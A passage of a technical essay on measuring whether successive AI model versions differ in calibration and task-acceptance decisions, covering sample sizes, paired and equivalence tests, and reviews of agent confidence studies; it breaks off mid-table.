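When both versions attempt the same tasks, the relevant standardised size is d_z, the mean difference divided by the SD of the task-by-task differences. It is useful for calculating sample sizes but not for judging importance. Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that d_z has no suggested benchmarks. It also depends on how similar the two versions are. If each version's squared errors have an SD of 0.25, a Brier difference of 0.02 gives a d_z of 0.06 when those errors are uncorrelated between versions and 0.13 when their correlation is 0.8, though the operator's losses are the same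 in both cases.

### The smallest difference that matters

The evaluator instead has to ask how large a difference would change the decision. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call this the smallest effect size of interest and say there is no universal rule for choosing it, because it depends on the consequences of acting on the result. For an agent, the main consequence is the harm from wrong acceptances.

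Suppose an operator receives 1,000 offers a day and the agent accepts 500. A success earns $1 and a failure costs $3, so each extra failure among the accepted tasks leaves the operator $4 worse off. The operator would keep the older version, or pay for recalibration, only if the newer version would otherwise earn over $100 a day less than the older one. A $100 loss equals 25 extra failures, or a drop of 5 percentage points in the success rate on accepted tasks. If a failure cost $7, the threshold would be 12.5 extra failures, or 2.5 points.

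This calculation covers only wrong acceptances. A newer version can also lose $1 each time it declines a task it would have solved. The payoff per offer reflects both kinds of mistake, and the operator's limit is $100/1,000 = $0.10 per offer.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical limit to go by use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This is a poor choice for an operator who knows the cost of failures, because it reflects the evaluation budget rather than the losses.

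The Brier score squares calibration errors, so converting the limit into Brier units requires care. A Brier difference of 0.02 that came purely from calibration would mean an error of 14 percentage points on every decision, and a difference of 0.05 would mean 22 points.

### Sample size for a Brier difference

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power with a significance level of 5%. The number of tasks follows in three steps:

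1. With n tasks, the standard error of the mean difference is SD/√n, where SD is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences in squared error.
2. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.
3. If the true difference is D, the observed difference exceeds D minus 0.84 standard errors in 80% of samples. For the test to reject in those samples, D has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

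Setting D = 2.8 × SD/√n and solving for n gives

n = (2.8 × SD / D)².

An SD of 0.25 is realistic, since the SD in the paired example with A and B is 0.256. With an SD of 0.25, the evaluator needs (2.8 × 0.25/0.02)² = 1,225 tasks to detect a Brier difference of 0.02, but only 196 to detect a difference of 0.05. Halving the difference quadruples the number of tasks. The evaluator should choose D beforehand from the costs and estimate the SD from a pilot run of both versions on perhaps 100 tasks. Because a pilot estimate is rough, the evaluator should add some tasks to the calculated number.

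The Brier score is an inefficient way to detect small calibration errors. If a newer version were 5 points too confident on every decision, its Brier score would rise by 0.0025, and with the same SD the test would need 78,400 tasks. Testing the confidence gap directly takes far fewer. If the two versions' outcomes differ on 20% of the tasks, the task-by-task differences have an SD of about √0.20 = 0.45, so the test needs roughly (2.8 × 0.45/0.05)² = 630 tasks. However, the gap misses errors that cancel, such as overconfidence on some tasks and underconfidence on others. The same calculation applies to the operator's limit of 5 points on accepted tasks, which takes about 630 accepted tasks, or 1,260 offers if the agent accepts half. The stricter limit of 2.5 points takes four times as many.

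### How pairing reduces the SD

The SD in the formula depends on how similarly the two versions behave. If their squared errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation r across tasks, then

SD² = s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂.

With s₁ = s₂ = 0.25, the number of tasks falls in proportion to 1 − r:

| Correlation between versions | SD of the differences | Tasks for 0.02 | Tasks for 0.05 |
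|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (or different tasks) | 0.35 | 2,450 | 392 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1,225 | 196 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 490 | 79 |

In the paired example, A and B have a correlation of 0.54, and pairing cuts the number of tasks needed to detect a difference of 0.02 from about 2,680 per version to 1,290. Kotawala found a similar reduction with real models. Across 40 comparisons of open models by accuracy, pairing reduced the number of tasks needed by a median factor of 2.15.

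Several common calculators give the number of cases per group for two separate groups. Kotawala also warns that some evaluators may mistakenly multiply this number by 1 − r. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this gives 515 tasks, about half of the 1,028 needed, because the calculators' figure omits a factor of two needed for the variance of a difference.

When outcomes are scored only as right or wrong, the SD is about the square root of the share of tasks on which the versions disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured this share in 1,707 comparisons of a language model with a compressed copy, which takes less memory to run. The median was 4.8% on GPQA and 14.0% on MMLU, so a comparison on MMLU needs nearly three times as many questions to detect the same difference, although GPQA is the harder test. Two successive versions probably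 disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, so these shares are likely too low for planning an upgrade test.

### A thousand steps are not a thousand decisions

An agent can state its confidence at every step of a task, which quickly produces thousands of rows. But steps of the same task share its difficulty and its final outcome, so they repeat much of the same information. With m steps per task and a correlation ρ between steps of the same task, the effective sample size is

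n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

For 100 tasks with 10 steps each and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 steps carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. The true standard error is √5.5, or about 2.3, times the one that ordinary software reports. Adding more steps per task hardly helps, because 100 tasks with ρ = 0.5 never carry more information than 200 independent steps.

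*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, making the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

Even a slight correlation matters when groups are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro into their 14 subjects, about 859 questions each. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation within subjects was 0.036, but it raised the number of questions needed to detect a difference from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains. The relevant correlation is between the two models' differences on each question, and here one model's lead came mostly from particular subjects.

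The remedy in a bootstrap is to resample whole tasks, keeping every step and run of both versions together, or whole groups if the tasks come in groups. A simpler method is to average each version's squared errors within a task, take one difference per task, and apply the ordinary paired test to those differences. This also works when the two versions take different numbers of steps.

### More runs or more tasks?

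Repeating each task several times reduces one source of noise, the luck of a single run. It doesn't reduce the other, which is that a different set of tasks would have given a different average. Miller's sample-size formula keeps the two apart. With K runs per task for each version,

n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ_old²/K + σ_new²/K) / D².

ω² is the variance across tasks of the true average difference between the versions, and each σ² is one version's average variance across runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the σ² terms.

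Miller gives an example with 198 questions, in which success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between the models. With 80% power, an evaluator can detect an accuracy difference of 13.2 points from one run per question, or 7.5 points from ten. By the same formula, adding more runs would never bring the detectable difference below 6.6 points. If the evaluator instead spent the same 1,980 runs per model on 1,980 different questions, the detectable difference would be 4.2 points.

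Extra runs are worth doing when tasks are limited, or when the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which requires more than one run per task.

### Recognising hard tasks and recognising failing attempts

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), an agent built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment, and stated at every step the probability that the whole run would succeed. Hathidara then trained the agent in four variants, rewarding confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The study compares an agent before and after training, but the same measurements apply to successive released versions of a model.

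A high AUROC for step-by-step confidence can arise because the agent's confidence is higher on easy tasks, because it is higher when an attempt is going well, or simply because it changes as the run goes on. Hathidara separates these explanations by restricting which steps it compares.

| AUROC | What it compares | Before training | After training, four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first three steps | any step of a successful run with any step of a failed one | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
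| Between tasks, first three steps | the same steps, each scored by its task's mean confidence | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within tasks, first three steps | successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Within tasks at equal depth, all steps | the same, at the same step number | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

The pooled AUROC rose in all four variants, and the intervals for the increases were all above zero. None of the within-task differences was distinguishable from zero. All four were slightly negative over the first three steps, and three of the four were slightly positive at equal depth. An operator could therefore expect the trained agent to be better at choosing which tasks to accept, but has no evidence that it is better at noticing that a run is about to fail. The trained agents also ranked tasks better at the first step, before any feedback from the environment,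 where the pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700.

Over whole runs, a step's position alone was a strong predictor of whether the run succeeded. Because failed runs last longer, a score that decreases with each step had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the untrained agent's confidence. In the first three steps, the same score was no better than chance.

The long failed runs also distort calibration over all steps. About 20% of runs succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to a successful run. Training lowered the ECE over all steps from 0.419 to 0.053–0.115, largely because mean confidence fell from 0.475 to 0.082–0.163. Hathidara notes that much of this gain comes from the agent learning how rarely steps lead to success, and treats AUROC and selective execution as the evidence of discrimination.

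One of Hathidara's measures is the success rate at equal acceptance. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, depending on the variant, and the interval for the improvement excluded zero in three of the four variants. The result also shows how pairing improves precision. In one variant, the success rate of 63.5% had an interval from 43% to 80%, while the paired improvement of 16 points had an interval from 5 to 22 points.

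The within-task results rest on very few tasks, because a task is informative only if the agent sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails. Of 128 tasks, 20 met this condition before training, and between 7 and 13 met it both before and after. At that rate, an evaluator would need to run roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tasks to get 100 that meet it both times. In TextWorld, a second environment, within-task AUROC did rise by 0.07 (interval 0.01 to 0.13) over the first three steps, but Hathidara could not separate the effect of the calibration reward from that of learning to state confidence in the right format.

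On ALFWorld, the intervals for the within-task change over the first three steps have lower ends between −0.26 and −0.12 and upper ends near 0.06, so they are too wide to show that this ability stayed the same.

### Showing that an upgrade left calibration unchanged

Developers and operators often want to claim exactly that nothing changed. No test can show that a difference is precisely zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The usual procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a margin M, an observed difference d̄ and a standard error SE, the evaluator computes

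(d̄ + M)/SE and (d̄ − M)/SE.

If the first test statistic is above 1.645 and the second is below −1.645, the evaluator rejects both a difference of −M or lower and a difference of M or higher. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −M and M.

Suppose the margin for the Brier difference is 0.02, the SD is 0.25 and the test has 1,225 tasks. The standard error is 0.0071. If the observed difference is 0.005, the two statistics are 3.5 and −2.1, so the versions are equivalent within the margin. Lakens describes four possible results when an evaluator also runs the ordinary test of a difference:

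| Tasks | Observed difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,225 | 0.005 | −0.007 to 0.017 | −0.009 to 0.019 | equivalent |
| 1,225 | 0.030 | 0.018 to 0.042 | 0.016 to 0.044 | different |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.004 to 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.013 | different, but by too little to matter |
| 100 | 0.005 | −0.036 to 0.046 | −0.044 to 0.054 | undetermined |

When the observed difference is 0.005, the ordinary test finds no significant difference with either 100 or 1,225 tasks, but only the 1,225-task sample supports a claim of equivalence. In real evaluations, a difference can also be statistically significant yet fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences in accuracy between the two languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, well inside its margin of 10.

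The result depends on the margin, so the evaluator has to justify the margin chosen. *NOLLI* based its 10-point margin on the width of its difficulty bands. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because 30 to 48 points separated its top group of models from the next, and it repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points. For an upgrade, the operator's own costs are a better basis. The operator with a limit of 5 points on accepted tasks would learn little from a finding of equivalence within 10 points.

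Equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of the same size. If the true difference is zero, Lakens's formula for 80% power gives

n = (2.93 × SD / M)²,

or about 1,340 tasks for a margin of 0.02. Singh's tables use 2.49 in place of 2.93, which gives only 60% power, so readers who want 80% should increase the listed numbers by about 39%. For MMLU with a margin of 2 points, this raises the requirement from 2,164 questions to about 3,000. If the true Brier difference were half the margin, the requirement for our example would rise from 1,340 tasks to nearly 3,900, and it grows without limit as the difference approaches the margin.

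Few published claims of equivalence meet this standard. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Equal average accuracy was weak support for such claims, because models with the same accuracy often differed on which questions they got right. This happened in 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, out of 1,707 comparisons in total.

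An equivalence test on the confidence gap can miss a change in calibration. Versions A and B both have a gap of 0, so with enough tasks they would pass the test, even though a stated confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% success rate for one and 70% for the other. To support the claim that calibration is unchanged, the evaluator should test whether the versions' success rates differ by less than the margin at every common confidence value. With a margin of 5 points, two confidence values and outcomes that differ between versions on 20% of tasks, this takes about 870 tasks at each value for an 80% chance of passing both tests.

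## What do agents that accept or decline tasks show about successive versions?

Barkan and colleagues tested several releases from each of three developers on the same coding tasks. The Anthropic models were Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Opus 4 and the Sonnet releases from 3.5 to 4.5. The OpenAI models included GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.1, and the Meta models came from the Llama 3, 3.1 and 4 generations. The developers have since replaced all of these versions. For example, GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results therefore describe past upgrades, and current versions may behave differently.

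### Predicting success before a single attempt

Barkan and colleagues ran one experiment on the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed each model a task, told it not to solve the task yet, and asked for the percentage chance that it would succeed in one attempt. They also warned it that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task in a separate run. Because a reasoning model could have worked out the solution privately before giving its estimate, they set the reasoning budget to zero. This made the estimate a forecast, but it also means that GPT-5.1 and the later Claude models ran without the reasoning they normally use on hard tasks.

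Every model was overconfident, and most had an AUROC above the chance level of 0.5. Barkan and colleagues publish each version's values as plots with 95% intervals and describe the trends in words. The table lists those trends for all three experiments.

| | Claude | GPT and o1 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence before a single task | falls as capability rises | no trend | no trend |
| AUROC before a single task | appears to rise with capability | no trend | no trend |
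| Earnings over nine contracts | rise greatly in the Sonnet models; Opus 4 does worse than all of them | rise greatly in GPT-4.5; stay near zero in GPT-4.1 | no comparable rise |
| Overconfidence during a long task | rises in every Sonnet model | falls substantially only in GPT-4o | not tested |

Newer versions therefore seem to discriminate better only in the Claude line, and even there most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models. The evidence for the Claude trend is also weaker than it looks. Barkan and colleagues ordered the models by average score on four benchmarks, not by release date, so the trend mixes version upgrades with differences in model size. They give an interval for each version but don't test the difference between a version and its successor.

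The fall in Claude's overconfidence could be partly due to greater ability. BigCodeBench is one of the four benchmarks used to order the models, so a model later in the ordering will usually solve more of its tasks, and higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. AUROC does not automatically rise with accuracy, so its apparent rise is better evidence that the later Claude models had learned something about which tasks they could solve.

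### Confidence over the course of a long task

Another experiment tracked an agent's confidence as it worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects. One task failed for technical reasons. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task and rarely needed more. After each call, it estimated its chance of resolving the issue with the calls it had left, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

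When an agent finished early, Barkan and colleagues used its last estimate from the run for every remaining step up to step 70. Each task therefore counts once at every step, so long failed runs don't outweigh short successful ones, whereas they did when Hathidara pooled all steps. But the average at step 60 includes estimates from many agents that had already finished.

Five of the ten configurations were from Anthropic and five were from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off and at medium effort). All ten were overconfident. Every Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

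The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence first climbed quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which separated successes from failures. It then climbed slowly on tasks they would fail, and the separation shrank. An operator who wants to stop failing runs would therefore get less help from a Sonnet agent's confidence late in a run than early on. Several Sonnet models recovered much of the separation when they reflected on the submitted work.

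Among OpenAI's models, the final estimate of the run had a significantly better AUROC than the first in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off, but not in GPT-5.1 at medium effort. An evaluator comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1 could therefore find that the upgrade kept or lost the ability to improve estimates during a run, depending on the reasoning setting.

More recent agent studies suggest that overconfidence has persisted, although some don't allow a comparison of successive releases. Kaddour and colleagues tested one model from each of three developers on the same 100 tasks. Across all models and methods, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed tasks were at least 0.7, while 11% of those for solved tasks were below 0.3. For estimates made before the work began, the 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5. With intervals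 this wide, also testing each model's predecessor would have revealed only a very large change.

Recalibration can remove most of the overconfidence without making the agent much better at choosing. For GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished work, a standard logistic correction lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so most of the corrected estimates must lie near the overall success rate of 35%. If the penalty for a wrong submission equaled the reward for a right one, an operator using these estimates would reject nearly everything. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that the confidence scores from the three prompting methods it tested were useful for ranking, but not as probabilities without recalibration.

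### Nine contracts in a row

In the contract experiment described earlier, a correct program earned the model $1 and an incorrect one cost it $1. Each model received nine offers in sequence, with its earlier decisions, programs and results still in its context. The 512 sequences covered every combination of solvable and unsolvable tasks across the nine offers.

Each model could solve half of the offered tasks, so differences in earnings are weak evidence of differences in coding ability. This control for accuracy has two drawbacks for comparing versions. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from tasks that all the original models had solved or all had failed, which excludes the tasks that an upgrade newly solves. The selection also distorts measured calibration. A version that solves 60% of the whole benchmark and always reports 0.6 is perfectly calibrated there, but it looks overconfident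 by 10 points on the contracts because it solves only half of them.

The acceptance rate limits what even a perfect judge of tasks can earn. If half the tasks are solvable and a model accepts a share q of at least one half, its average profit per offer cannot exceed

1 − q dollars.

A model that accepts 90% of offers can earn at most $0.10 per offer, however well it ranks them. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its confidence or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in AUROC. Barkan and colleagues therefore attribute the extra profit mainly to accepting fewer contracts.

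All the models reported an average confidence above 0.5 at the ninth contract, even though they had failed about half of the contracts in their memory. The prompt had told them to treat an accepted failure as a sign of overconfidence and to choose more carefully. Lower acceptance may therefore partly reflect this instruction rather than a better estimate of the model's own abilities.

With 512 trials at each position, the 95% margin of error for the average profit is at most about 9 cents. A paired comparison would be more precise, since most models received identical sequences. The pairing is incomplete for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, the newest versions in their lines, because they came out after Barkan and colleagues had built the sequences and some of their tasks had to be swapped.

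### A wrong estimate or a wrong decision

An agent can accept too many tasks because it overestimates its chance of success, or because it accepts even when its own estimate is too low to justify the risk. Both faults raise the acceptance rate, so the rate cannot be used to distinguish them.

Suppose versions D, E and F each receive 1,000 contracts that earn $1 for success and lose $1 for failure. All three would succeed on 350 of the first 500 and 150 of the other 500, and all three give the first 500 higher confidence, so each has an AUROC of 0.70.

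| | Version D | Version E | Version F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the two groups | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.6 |
| Actual success rates | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Confidence needed to accept | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Confidence gap | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Earnings | $0 | $0 | $200 |
| Fault | estimate | decision | both, in opposite directions |

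An evaluator can detect wrong estimates by comparing confidence with outcomes, including the outcomes of declined tasks. This comparison shows that version D is overconfident by 25 points and version E is not. To detect wrong decisions, the evaluator finds the confidence cut-off that best predicts which tasks a version accepts, then measures how far it is from the cut-off that the payoffs call for, which is 0.5 here. Version D follows the correct cut-off, but version E accepts contracts that would lose money on average according to its own confidence estimates. Recalibration would help D, while E needs a different decision rule.

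Version F makes both errors and earns more than the other two. It declines contracts to which it gives a 0.6 chance of success, although by that estimate each is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = $0.20. Their actual success rate is 0.3, so declining them avoids a loss. If its successor reported the correct 0.7 and 0.3 but kept the same cut-off of 0.75, it would accept nothing and earn nothing, so the upgrade would improve calibration but cost the operator $200.

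By the end of its nine contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 behaved somewhat like version F. It was still overconfident, but cautious enough to decline many of the tasks it would have failed. GPT-4.1 remained closer to version D.

Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's choices by its balance at the time, from −$8 to $8, and found the cut-off in stated probability that predicted the most choices correctly in each group. These cut-offs predicted nearly all of each model's decisions. The models decided consistently given their stated probabilities, and their losses came mainly from errors in those probabilities.

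The match is less impressive for a model that almost always accepts. If it takes 95% of the offers, a cut-off of zero already predicts 95% of its choices. Some groups are also tiny: a model can hold $8 before the ninth offer only if the first eight tasks were all solvable, which happens in 2 of the 512 sequences. Evaluators who repeat this check on two versions should fit the cut-off on some of the decisions, test it on the rest, and report the acceptance rate with the result.

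The cut-offs also show how each model treats risk. At the cut-off p_T it is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p_T × u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u(w) is the value that its choices place on a balance of w dollars. A cut-off of 0.5 means that winning a dollar matters as much as losing one. At a cut-off of 0.7, winning a dollar is worth only 0.3/0.7 = 43% as much as avoiding the loss of one. Every model was risk-averse at every balance, although most were less so once they had lost more than $2. This explains why a small drop in confidence could produce a large drop in acceptance: many of a cautious model's estimates may lie just above its cut-off.

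Whether risk aversion is a fault depends on what the operator wants. The models were prompted to maximise profit, and the best cut-off for that goal is 0.5 if the estimates are accurate. An operator who would rather earn a little less than risk a run of failures might want a higher cut-off.

### Does confidence cause the decision?

In the contract experiment, the model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same line, with the estimate first. The two might match because the model picks a decision that fits the number it has just written. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by recording confidence in a separate run, and then tested causation by changing the model's internal state. They used short factual questions with four answer options, in four phases:

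1. The model had to answer. The researchers recorded its token probabilities, rescaled to match accuracy, and its stated confidence.
2. It received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers raised or lowered its internal confidence while it could abstain.
4. They told it to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

The main analyses cover GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. They exclude Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results apply to models that abstain more often.

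GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% and was right on 69.1% of the rest. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and 10 points more confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily the relevant knowledge could be retrieved. But a statistical model using confidence alone left much of the variation in GPT-4o's choices unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 (1 is a perfect fit).

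For the intervention, Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma 3 27B's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, in 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases. They then added the average difference to the activations or subtracted it from them while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without intervention. This rate rose to 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. As Gemma answered more questions, its accuracy on the ones it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

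A further analysis attributes 67.1% of this effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The first figure needs caution because the supposed cause and its effect are almost the same thing. The analysis measures confidence as the best answer's probability minus the probability of abstaining, and Gemma always chooses the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when this difference is negative. The researchers also used this difference to choose the high- and low-confidence cases, so the intervention may have changed Gemma's general readiness to answer as well as its estimate of being right.

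Better support comes from the finding that confidence recorded in the first phase, when the models could not abstain, still predicted later abstention in all four models. Together with the intervention, this makes it reasonable to read confidence as a main basis for deciding whether to answer a short question. Neither result shows that an agent's stated estimate controls whether it takes on an hour of work with tools.

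The decision rule varied considerably between models in the last phase. On questions where GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, a model following the instructions exactly would abstain only when the threshold was above 80%. GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. A one-point rise in confidence offset a rise in the threshold of 1.80 points in GPT-4o, 1.49 in the Qwen model, 1.05 in the DeepSeek model and 0.66 in Gemma. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on question answering, also attributes some differences between models to their decision thresholds. Two versions from one developer could differ in the same way, and the newer one would then accept more or fewer tasks at the same confidence.

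Part of GPT-4o's apparent caution could come from how its confidence was measured. The 80% is a rescaled token probability, and the model's stated confidence also helped predict its choices. If the model acts on a lower internal estimate, it follows the instructions more closely than it appears to. Evaluators should therefore check any decision error they report against a second measure of confidence.

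The wording of the instruction also affects how often a model abstains. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%. If a new version's acceptance rate changes while its confidence stays the same, the evaluator should repeat the test with reworded instructions before concluding that the version is more or less inclined to accept tasks.

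## Have newer versions been better calibrated?

Newer versions of commercial models have mostly scored better on calibration than earlier ones from the same developer. Updates to open models have usually brought no clear change. Few of the studies tested whether the differences could be due to chance, and most of the gains came partly from higher accuracy. The studies covered single questions and proofs, but not agents that choose their own tasks.

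Nearly all of the evidence comes from independent researchers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, and none of the studies below tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Some recent evaluations include only one model from each developer. For example, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) collects confidence estimates from six agents searching financial documents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but reports no results for their predecessors on that task.

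### Claude and Gemini versions on 200 questions

The longest series of versions comes from ffrench-Constant and colleagues. Their benchmark has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model cannot know. Each model answered every question three times at temperature 1.0, stating its confidence along with each answer in the same response. The table shows the mean and standard deviation across the three runs.

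| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% ± 0.8 | 0.191 ± 0.005 | 0.124 ± 0.013 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% ± 0.0 | 0.149 ± 0.006 | 0.141 ± 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% ± 1.8 | 0.103 ± 0.006 | 0.069 ± 0.009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% ± 0.3 | 0.251 ± 0.002 | 0.169 ± 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% ± 0.6 | 0.183 ± 0.003 | 0.110 ± 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% ± 1.0 | 0.145 ± 0.001 | 0.096 ± 0.013 |
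| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% ± 1.1 | 0.213 ± 0.011 | 0.198 ± 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% ± 0.8 | 0.103 ± 0.012 | 0.086 ± 0.019 |

The Brier score improved with every new version in all three lines. ECE also improved, except between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. The study did not test any of these differences. The six Claude versions answered every question in every run, so refusals cannot explain the differences between them. Reasoning effort, which the paper reports only for GPT-5, might explain them.

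ffrench-Constant and colleagues themselves warn that newer models are not always better calibrated. Their example is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst Brier score of the 15 models (0.367), well behind Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.227). But Flash-Lite is a smaller model than Flash, and they did not test an earlier Flash-Lite. Size matters on this benchmark. Opus 4.5 scored 0.034 better than the smaller Sonnet 4.5, almost as large a difference as the 0.042 between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5.

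### How the Brier score and ECE can disagree

From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the Brier score fell by 0.042 while ECE rose by 0.017. The earlier example of a version that always reports 0.6 shows how this can happen. When its success rate rises from 60% to 80%, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.20, but its Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.20 because it fails less often.

Most of the Opus result has this kind of cause. Using the published accuracies, the outcome variance, which is the part of the Brier score that depends only on accuracy, is 0.673 × 0.327 = 0.220 for Opus 4.1 and 0.745 × 0.255 = 0.190 for Opus 4.5. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for 0.030 of the 0.042 difference through this term alone.

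The other 0.012 comes from the calibration term and resolution combined. If the calibration term rose along with ECE, resolution must have improved by more than 0.012. Opus 4.5 would then be better than Opus 4.1 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, even though its stated confidence is further from its success rate.

Models with the same Brier score can also differ in calibration. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but Gemini's smoothed calibration error was about twice as large (0.115 against 0.059). Gemini answered more questions correctly, which offset its worse calibration.

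### What three runs leave out

The standard deviations in the table show how much the results vary when a model answers the same 200 questions again. They do not show how much the results would vary with other questions. Opus 4.5 was right on exactly 149 questions in all three runs, so the standard deviation of its accuracy is 0. Yet its accuracy on questions of this kind is still uncertain, with a standard error of

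√(0.745 × 0.255 / 200) = 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points.

For the same reason, the difference in Brier score between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 is far less certain than it looks. If the runs were the only source of random variation, its standard error would be 0.0045 and the difference of 0.042 would be more than nine standard errors. But if the question-by-question differences in squared error have a standard deviation of 0.25, the value used earlier for sample sizes, the standard error is 0.25/√200 = 0.018 and the difference is only 2.4 standard errors. By the same estimate, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 2.6 standard errors and the one from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 is 2.1. All three would be statistically significant at the 5% level, but not by much, and the actual standard deviation could be higher or lower than 0.25.

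The choice of questions matters most for the 50 that a model can only guess. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that strong models reported about 25% confidence on these but were right far more often. How underconfident a version appears on these questions depends on whether its guesses happen to match the particular answers.

Small samples also inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated version spread 200 answers evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE would be about 0.07 by chance. Opus 4.6's confidences cover the whole scale, so its ECE of 0.069 may be mostly noise. Because this bias is largest for well-calibrated versions, the true improvement over Opus 4.5 is probably larger than the measured 0.072.

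### GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol on matching texts to authors

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that are about two years apart. The models read three short answers to an exam question about happiness, matched them to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45, and gave a confidence for each match. Every row of the table except the last covers the condition in which the prompt gave no information about where the texts came from. The last row pools four versions of the prompt.

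| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
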